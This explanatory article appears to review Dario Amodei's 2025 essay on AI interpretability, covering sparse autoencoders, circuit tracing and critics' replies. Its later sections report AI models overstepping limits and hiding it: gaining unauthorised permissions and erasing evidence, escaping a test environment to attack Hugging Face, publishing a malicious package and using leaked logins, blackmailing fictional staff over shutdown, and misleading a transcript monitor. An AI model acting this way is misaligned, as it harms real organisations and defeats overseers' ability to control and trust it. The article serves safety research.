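# Dario Amodei's 2025 call for industry-wide investment in AI interpretability

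## The April 2025 essay and the terms needed to read it

*The Urgency of Interpretability* is an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Amodei argues that this research has begun to succeed but AI is advancing faster, and that many more people should help interpretability catch up before models become very powerful. He published the essay on his personal website on 24 April 2025. He announced it that day in a post that the newsletter The Current reproduces, and Gülen (2025) reported on it the next day in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

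Amodei addresses much of the essay to Anthropic's rivals. He names Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and he tells competitors to invest in interpretability too if they don't want Anthropic to turn it into a commercial advantage. He also appeals to academics, independent researchers, governments, and neuroscientists looking for a new subject.

Amodei makes three proposals. Companies, universities, non-profits and independent researchers should work more on interpretability. Governments should require AI developers to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, without prescribing what those practices must be. Governments should also use controls on chip exports to China to create a "security buffer", meaning a lead over China. Democracies could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready before they build the most powerful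 AI.

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a tool that would examine a model's internals and reliably reveal a wide range of problems, from a tendency to deceive to weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic aims to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Why a model's numbers do not show its reasons

A programmer wrote the code that lets a customer tip the driver in a food delivery app, but nobody writes the corresponding steps in a language model. Its developers choose an architecture, a large body of text and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Nothing in that process favours weights that a person could understand. Amodei describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and one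 of the first to attempt a systematic study of network internals.

When a user types a question, the model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new lists for the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The developer can see all of these numbers but doesn't know what they mean. Knowing that the four-thousandth number in the tenth layer was 2.7 doesn't explain why the model answered "Austin". *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, a 2024 summary by Anthropic, gives the main reason, which is that each concept involves many of the numbers and each number plays a part in many concepts.

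An obvious alternative is to ask the model. This is a black-box method, a test that uses only what the model is given and what it writes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of how this can mislead. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the 1. The same problem affects the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model.

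Black-box tests catch many problems, and Anthropic relies on them. Amodei objects specifically to using them to detect deception, because the evidence then comes from the model suspected of deceiving. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Amodei is mostly concerned with mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to break a network into understandable parts and show how they interact. The natural part to start with is the neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image-recognition networks found neurons with clear functions, such as one that responded to wheels and another that responded to cars. The car neuron's response depended partly on whether wheel neurons were active below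 the body of the vehicle.

In language models, some neurons had a clear meaning, but Amodei recalls that most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. A feature usually spreads over many neurons. If one treats a layer's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, a feature is a direction in that space. A well-known early example comes from models that represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The definition of a feature is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei co-authored, considers three definitions and adopts one as a working definition, without strong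 commitment to it.

That paper also gives the standard explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared. When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced evenly as the corners of a pentagon.

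Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives 0.31, a false signal that a threshold can filter out. Readings along the two farther directions are negative, and the network sets negative values to zero. The scheme fails when two features on either side of a third are active together. Their sum points in the third feature's direction, so the third reads 0.62 although it is absent, while the two active features read only 0.19 each. Overlapping is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. Most concepts meet this condition; few sentences, for example, mention both lithium and Margaret Thatcher.

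The tradeoff is much better in larger spaces. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks but said they did not know how far the result applied to real ones. Others have left open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

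### Sparse autoencoders and the count of features

If concepts overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. By 2025 the most popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to split a model's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

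Their SAE has two steps. An encoder takes the list of numbers *x* from the model's middle layer and assigns a strength *f* to each entry in a large dictionary of features, setting most strengths to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the directions *d* of the active features, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant *b*:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both steps to make the following quantity as small as possible:

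‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. They find out what a feature represents afterwards, by reading the passages on which it is most active or by having another AI model read them. In Sonnet they found features for cities, scientists and chemical elements, and more abstract ones for bugs in code and for keeping secrets.

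Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Sonnet, and he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 33,554,432 entries, but about 65% of them were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million words and word fragments. That leaves roughly 12 million working features from one layer of the model, or a little over 1% of Amodei's billion. Even some common knowledge was missing. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Building a bigger dictionary was not a practical solution, because Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features would take far more computing power than it had used to train Sonnet.

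The reconstruction was also imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced part of the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction of it. GPT-4 then predicted words only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, because the SAE had missed information that GPT-4 used.

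### Steering and probes

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activity. One of Sonnet's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put this "Golden Gate Claude" online for 24 hours as a research demonstration. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

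The stunt tested whether the bridge feature affected what the model wrote, since a feature could be active whenever the bridge came up without influencing the answers. Turning the feature up changed the answers, which showed that it had an effect. Turning up a feature for scam emails likewise led Sonnet to draft a scam that it would normally refuse to write.

Steering does not prove that a feature's label is complete. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the research, most of this feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of its strongest activations came from references to the bridge, but that weaker ones also came from other landmarks. The label therefore describes only the strongest activations well. This matters for safety checks because a feature labelled "deception" may be active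 for many harmless reasons.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. To build one for falsehood, a researcher could record the activity while the model reads a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. Probes take little compute to train, but the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and must choose the examples well. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe detects a correlation, so it may pick up something that merely accompanies falsehood in the examples. Templeton and colleagues made a few probe-like directions from the handful of examples they had used to find their features, and these mostly failed to steer the model. They cautioned that the result applied to very small sets of examples, so it is weak evidence about a probe trained on thousands.

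### Circuits and the Dallas example

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

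The experiment behind it comes from a 2025 paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studied a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers first build a "replacement model", which imitates the original but uses features in place of many of its neurons. They then graph which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they check it against the original model.

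In the Dallas case, the checks supported the two-step explanation well. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" would not behave like this. Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route, a detail that Amodei leaves out.

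The Dallas example was one of the successes. The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. A person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. The method also used the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them.

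### The field in April 2025

This was the state of the art when Amodei wrote. Anthropic had published the two circuit-tracing papers on 27 March 2025, four weeks before the essay, and they were much of the reason he thought the field was close to a breakthrough. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, was even more confident. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, that within a year or two people would know more about how these models think than about how humans do. Two months earlier, Batson had co-written the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which judged that the field still had a long way to go on most of its goals. The two positions are compatible, but the review is the better guide to what the tools could do at the time.

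Other organisations also worked on interpretability. Olah had worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, and Amodei acknowledges that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts". Researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and the start-up Goodfire helped write the review. Amodei's policy proposals also built on earlier positions. Anthropic had already suggested disclosure rules to a task force in California, and he had long supported chip export controls.

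All this makes the essay's influence hard to isolate. A laboratory that published interpretability research in the summer of 2025 may have started it the year before, and a student who began studying circuits may have read the March papers but not the essay. Judging how any party responded requires knowing what it did before and after April 2025 and whether it cited the essay as a reason. If a party increased its effort without citing the essay, Amodei may have persuaded it, or it may equally have been following existing plans.

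## Why Amodei says interpretability must mature before powerful AI

Amodei's case for hurrying has four premises and a conclusion. He doesn't number them, but the argument runs like this:

1. Developers grow AI models instead of designing them, so they can't tell in advance what tendencies a model will have.
2. A deceptive model could pass tests of its behaviour.
3. Inspecting a model's internal computations gives a check that doesn't rely on what the model says or does.
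4. AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.
5. Interpretability must therefore advance faster than it would on its current course.

Amodei attributes much of the uncertainty about AI risk to the way models are grown through training. Training might give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, which ordinary software would never develop. Nobody can detect deceitful thoughts inside a model, so the case for worrying rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others find laughable. Amodei says he sympathises with both reactions. Misuse is also hard to prevent, because developers learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, only when somebody finds one that works. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

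Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses" to describe what he calls powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats his 2024 definition of such a model, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. His argument depends on this judgement as much as on his forecasts, because someone content to rely on other safeguards could accept every date and still see no reason to hurry.

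### The timetable

In April 2025 Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. If powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027, it would come two to nine years before the tool for checking it.

Both dates are uncertain. Amodei says powerful AI could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027," but it could also come later. His forecast for interpretability assumes the field's current trajectory, which he wrote the essay to change. Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting "most model problems" would also give developers a useful tool sooner, and a one- or two-year lead over China could allow some extra time. Even so, he was asking for a large acceleration, since the field would have to do at least five years' work in under three to have the MRI-like tool he describes by the end of 2027.

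Amodei responds to the gap by arguing that interpretability is not "all-or-nothing". In his view, every advance helps developers find more problems and so improves the odds that powerful AI goes well, even if the full MRI comes too late. As an early example, he describes an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

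A calculation supports Amodei up to a point. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and checks it with a tool that catches half of all deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of deception falls to about 5%. With a tool that catches 95% of deceptive models, it falls to just over 0.5%. The weaker tool is still worth having, but a 5% chance of deception is high for a system that might run much of the economy. Partial progress in interpretability would therefore reduce the danger but not enough to make such a system safe.

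The calculation also assumes that training has not taught the model to evade the tool. Amodei deals with that danger in a footnote.

### Interpretability as a test set

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one part of their data, the training set, and measure its performance on the rest, the test set. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set, but only if the researchers have kept the test questions out of training.

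In footnote 8, Amodei proposes that developers use interpretability as a test set, an independent check on whether their methods for making a model behave well have worked or have only made it appear well behaved. Those methods, such as training on human ratings of the model's answers, would act as the training set. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on the outputs of interpretability tools, and that they should not consult those tools too many times while adjusting a single model.

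The first rule matters because a developer who penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception can no longer rely on that probe to show that the model is honest. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty. The model might stop deceiving people, or it might represent deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Both changes reduce the penalty equally well, so when the probe detects nothing, the developer can't tell which one has happened.

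Repeated checking causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose a check misses a deceptive model 10% of the time, and a developer keeps retraining and rechecking until the check finds nothing. If every version is deceptive and the misses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 versions will pass. This limits Amodei's comparison with a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Unlike a tumour, which doesn't change its appearance because of what the last scan showed, a model may learn to pass the scan while still being deceptive if the developer uses each result to guide further training.

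Developers have found a similar rule hard to keep. Anthropic tries not to train its models on their chain of thought, because doing so might teach them to hide their actual reasoning. But according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), several configuration errors caused a fraction of its training runs to include training on the chain of thought.

### Can tests of behaviour reveal deception?

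Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to the essay in May 2025 in a personal capacity. He originally argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After rereading the essay, he added a note saying that this was a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made, and apologised for the mistake. He stood by the substance of his argument but redirected it mainly at a weaker claim, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda said he had once believed both claims.

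Amodei writes that dealing with deception and similar risks will require people to see inside models much more clearly than they can today. However, he does not treat interpretability as sufficient by itself. In footnotes, he says that questioning a model is "not necessarily useless" and that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

Nanda accepts that black-box methods have serious flaws. Models can already detect when someone is testing them, and a sufficiently capable one could give whatever answers its developers wanted. But he objects that people who stress these flaws often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors in current tools limit what researchers can conclude, even when a model isn't deceptive. Proving that something is absent is especially hard. A researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it, and it is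 unclear whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule one out. Others go further and argue that neural networks are too complex for this kind of explanation.

Nanda also thinks that developers can make black-box methods much stronger. They could:

- have a second model read the chain of thought for signs of bad intent;
- edit the chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test;
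- question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies;
- set up tempting situations in which a model with hidden aims might reveal them.

He concluded that, without a major breakthrough, neither approach was likely to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) highly reliable, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommended combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability, though he ranked monitoring the chain of thought ahead of it for early powerful systems. This practical approach later shaped his team's research programme. He was less sure about the long run, because large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve what human researchers could not.

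Nanda and Amodei both want developers to use internal and external methods together, and both value interpretability because it may catch problems that other tests miss. But Amodei expects it to become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI", while Nanda doubts that human researchers will achieve this with anything like today's methods. The evidence available in 2025 favored Nanda, since circuit tracing still failed on most prompts. The dispute is about future research, though, and Nanda said he wasn't very confident in his forecast.

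### What Amodei kept and changed in January 2026

On 26 January 2026, Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much longer essay about the risks of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised his warnings the same day. The essay presents interpretability as the second of four defences against AI systems that act against human wishes. The others are better training, monitoring models in use and publishing the problems found, and coordination across industry and society, including legislation.

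Amodei gives most attention to training, especially to the "constitution", a document of values and principles that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character. His goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of that document. He was fairly optimistic that this training would hold up in unfamiliar situations, but said there was no way to know for sure. Interpretability remains the independent check on that training. He compares a model to a clockwork watch that ticks normally but will break down next month. Opening the watch may reveal the weak part before it fails. Similarly, he argues, researchers who understand a model's internals could in principle work out what it would do in a situation they cannot test.

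Amodei also had better evidence that a model could pass behavioural tests without being safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some of Anthropic's pre-release tests that it was being tested. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internal activity so that it would treat the situation as real, and the model then behaved worse. This experiment combined interpretability with behavioural testing, because the researchers measured the effect of the internal change by observing the model's behaviour.

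Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved back slightly. He now thought it could be as little as one to two years away, which means 2027 or early 2028, though he said it could take considerably longer. His discussion of interpretability gave no new date for a working MRI, but he reported that Anthropic had begun using interpretability to look for deception and power-seeking in new models before release. He described improving Claude's training and checking the results as a "back-and-forth process", which is the kind of repeated use that he had warned developers in footnote 8 to limit.

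Amodei's account of the evidence changed most. In April 2025 he wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking. He later wrote of "ample evidence" that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and listed deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours observed. Most of his examples came from laboratory experiments, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were in charge of shutting it down. Amodei responded to the criticism that such experiments are artificial by arguing that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards.

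### The incidents of 2026

In footnote 3, Amodei accepted that models could lie in somewhat artificial experiments and that real models sometimes did something like cheating on a test. One such model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. His original claim that evidence was missing applied only to dangerous behaviour that had emerged more naturally and to a general intent to deceive people in order to gain power.

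The case closest to deliberate concealment became public in April 2026, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged it to be the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions, but said it could still take concerning actions to get round obstacles. In a case described in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. Researchers found features for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" in its internal activity. A tool that turns internal activity into English translated the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

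This is good evidence for Amodei's view that internals can reveal what behaviour leaves unclear. The transcript contained the suspicious action, but the internal readings pointed to its purpose. Stronger evidence comes from training, where the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the system grading it but wrote none of this down, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed it. Such cases were extremely rare, and nearly all the severe ones involved earlier versions of the model.

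The incidents that did harm outside Anthropic came to light through test transcripts and outside reports. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, had taken unauthorised actions on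 the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5's actions worried Anthropic most. The model was supposed to break into a fictional company's computers. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

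Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this more or less at face value, then investigated whether the model had good grounds for saying so. The strongest results came from black-box experiments:

- Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in only 1% of its actions.
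- At one point in the transcript, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful actions about as often as before.
- The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions. When the researchers described the answer as a private note, the figure rose to 27%.

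The interpretability results supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool that translates its activity into English indicated that the environment was real. But the tool's translations can be false, and some of the other behavior it described could be innocent. It described one answer as "building a justification for continuing", which might mean only that the model was writing out an argument for continuing. Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own. Its researchers most trusted the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions, because they had the most experience with both.

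The investigation also showed that a chain of thought can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the others as harmless. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. This supports Amodei's warning against trusting a model's own account, but it also supports Nanda's view, because the remedy was a better black-box test.

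Anthropic blamed the incidents on recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no sign that Claude tried to hide its actions or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. The incidents therefore provide half of the evidence Amodei said was missing in 2025. Models did dangerous things to real systems without anyone training them to do so for an experiment, although they were carrying out hacking exercises with their usual safeguards switched off. No one has yet found a general intent to deceive people for the sake of power.

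Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. If Amodei's watch analogy holds, interpretability should be most valuable in untested situations like this one, but in 2026 it was not yet good enough to help. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted Hubinger the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president said could qualify as human-level AI.

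### Evidence that could justify slowing down

In footnote 11, Amodei says he doubts that companies could slow down to address risks, even in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He thinks a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous, and he considers interpretability the most likely source of this "smoking gun". Better interpretability tools might therefore help bring about a slowdown, which would give the field more time to mature.

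Amodei was still sceptical in January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He still hoped democracies could use a lead over authoritarian countries to build powerful AI more carefully, but he no longer singled out interpretability as the reason. He now expected disclosure laws to help show how serious the risks were, and said stronger evidence of them would justify stricter rules.

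When companies began to slow down that summer, the evidence came mostly from outside the models. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators knew that OpenAI's agents had understood what they were doing because one had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that they should continue. Anthropic paused some tests and higher-risk training, and at the end of August it called for the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible".

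These events support Amodei's view that strong evidence could make some slowing possible, but not his guess about where the evidence would come from. A break-in at a real company is easier for outsiders to understand, and harder to dismiss, than a pattern of activity inside a model. Internal evidence could still matter more if a future model behaved well in every test and hid its reasoning. The Mythos Preview training episode is the closest published example of this so far.

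## The published case against more investment

Neel Nanda doubted that interpretability could make AI highly reliable, but he still wanted people to work on it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, went further with Laura Hiscott. On 15 May 2025, three weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, they published a reply in AI Frontiers. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* mentions Amodei by name and argues that mechanistic interpretability gets more attention than its results deserve. Hendrycks and Hiscott want funders to scale it down, and they advise anyone planning for AI safety to assume that it won't succeed.

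Hendrycks and Hiscott object to attempts to break a network into parts and explain its behaviour from the bottom up, but not to every kind of research on a model's internals.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, meaning that they have a huge number of components, many weak connections between them, and properties that a small group of the same components would lack. They also argue that this complexity is what makes the models capable. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott also question whether a model reasons in steps that a person could follow. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the one beside it.

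Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation of the whole model that fit into a paragraph would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation existed, they say, developers could probably have built a far simpler model instead.

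A short explanation of a model can keep the main patterns, but it loses the edge cases, the unusual situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. These cases are often the dangerous ones. If a model handles a billion requests a day and an explanation correctly predicts what it will do on 99.99% of them, the explanation will still be wrong on 100,000 requests a day. Those requests are more likely than the rest to include attacks and strange situations.

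The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model can be summarised, but a safety team may need much less than that. The circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin can be described in one sentence, even though it leaves nearly all of the model unexplained. One person does not have to remember the whole explanation either, since programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code that none of them could recite. The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because a check for deception is most valuable in situations nobody thought to test.

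### Findings that did not last

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review five lines of interpretability research and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". One of the five is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. In one test, the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they can't have shown much about what the network had learned. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind used it to detect harmful intent.

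A third example is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, had meanings that people could recognise. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for a property that the sentences shared. The patterns they found made the neurons seem easy to interpret. When they repeated the experiment on the same neurons with different collections of text, the neurons responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

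*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of such research, lists the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. First, each collection of text has its own peculiarities. Second, BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly tend to resemble one another whatever the neuron does. Third, the people looking for patterns sometimes made mistakes. An auditor could be misled in the same way by labelling a neuron "deception" on the basis of encyclopaedia articles and relying on that label while the model is writing code.

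The fourth example, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), tested whether circuit analysis would work on a large model. DeepMind researchers studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, as it answered multiple-choice questions. They examined only the narrow step in which the model, having identified the right answer, finds the letter next to it. They found a small set of components that produced the letter. Some were attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. These heads seemed to work partly by tracking an answer's position in the list, such as "third item".

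That explanation held for ordinary questions labelled A, B, C and D. When the researchers included questions with random labels, it accounted for only part of what the heads did. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the work took months, and they infer that other parts of the model must also be involved. The DeepMind researchers concluded more narrowly that they had more to learn about how these heads operate. They also found that their existing techniques worked on a model of this size, which was the question in their paper's title.

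Both examples are fair evidence that a neat explanation can fail when the text changes. The list as a whole is weaker evidence against the research Amodei was promoting. Saliency maps don't break a network into parts, so their failure has little bearing on mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott also leave out the circuit-tracing papers that Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier.

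### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than what each one contributes. They point out that removing entire layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any one component.

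In a simple version of representation engineering, a researcher records a model's activity on two sets of prompts, one that leads it to answer honestly and one that leads it to lie. The difference between the two sets of recordings gives a direction for honesty, which the researcher can use to monitor the model (probing) or make it more honest (steering). Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering with making models more honest and more resistant to attack, editing their values, and removing knowledge that people could use for harm. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he has a stake in it, much as Amodei does in Anthropic's research.

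Probing and steering are both interpretability in the broad sense, and Anthropic uses both. When its researchers changed a test model's internal activity so that the model would treat a test as real, their method was closer to representation engineering than to circuit tracing. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that an "MRI for AI" would be useful. They note that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so they think Amodei's analogy supports their approach better than his.

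The disagreement is therefore narrower than the article's title suggests, but it still affects what a funder would pay for. Amodei wants a tool that reveals a wide range of problems, including ones nobody has thought of. A researcher who has built a direction for honesty can check for dishonesty, but might miss a tendency to sabotage code. Splitting a model's activity into parts could in principle reveal something the researcher wasn't looking for.

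Hendrycks and Hiscott also differ from Amodei on training. They propose that developers set safety objectives for a model's representations and engineer the model to meet them. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's advice, in footnote 8, to keep interpretability as an independent test set. A developer could follow both only by keeping some measurements out of training.

### Potts's answers to the sceptics

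In August 2025 Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford University, drafted a response to the field's critics for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) doesn't name Hendrycks and Hiscott but answers several of the same objections.

Potts replies to people who think neural networks are too complex to understand that these are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. This is only partly convincing. Amodei's case begins from the fact that developers did not design what a model learns, and a system can follow fixed rules and still be too complicated to explain. But researchers do have one big advantage over biologists,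 because they can record every number inside a model, change any of them, and run the same prompt again.

Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful. In 2013, two researchers used a new method for examining an image-recognition network to build a better one. Later studies of how language models keep track of word order helped developers build models that can handle very long texts. Potts counts a lot of informal analysis as interpretability, so his list is longer than a stricter definition would allow. Even so, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh if better models count as a return.

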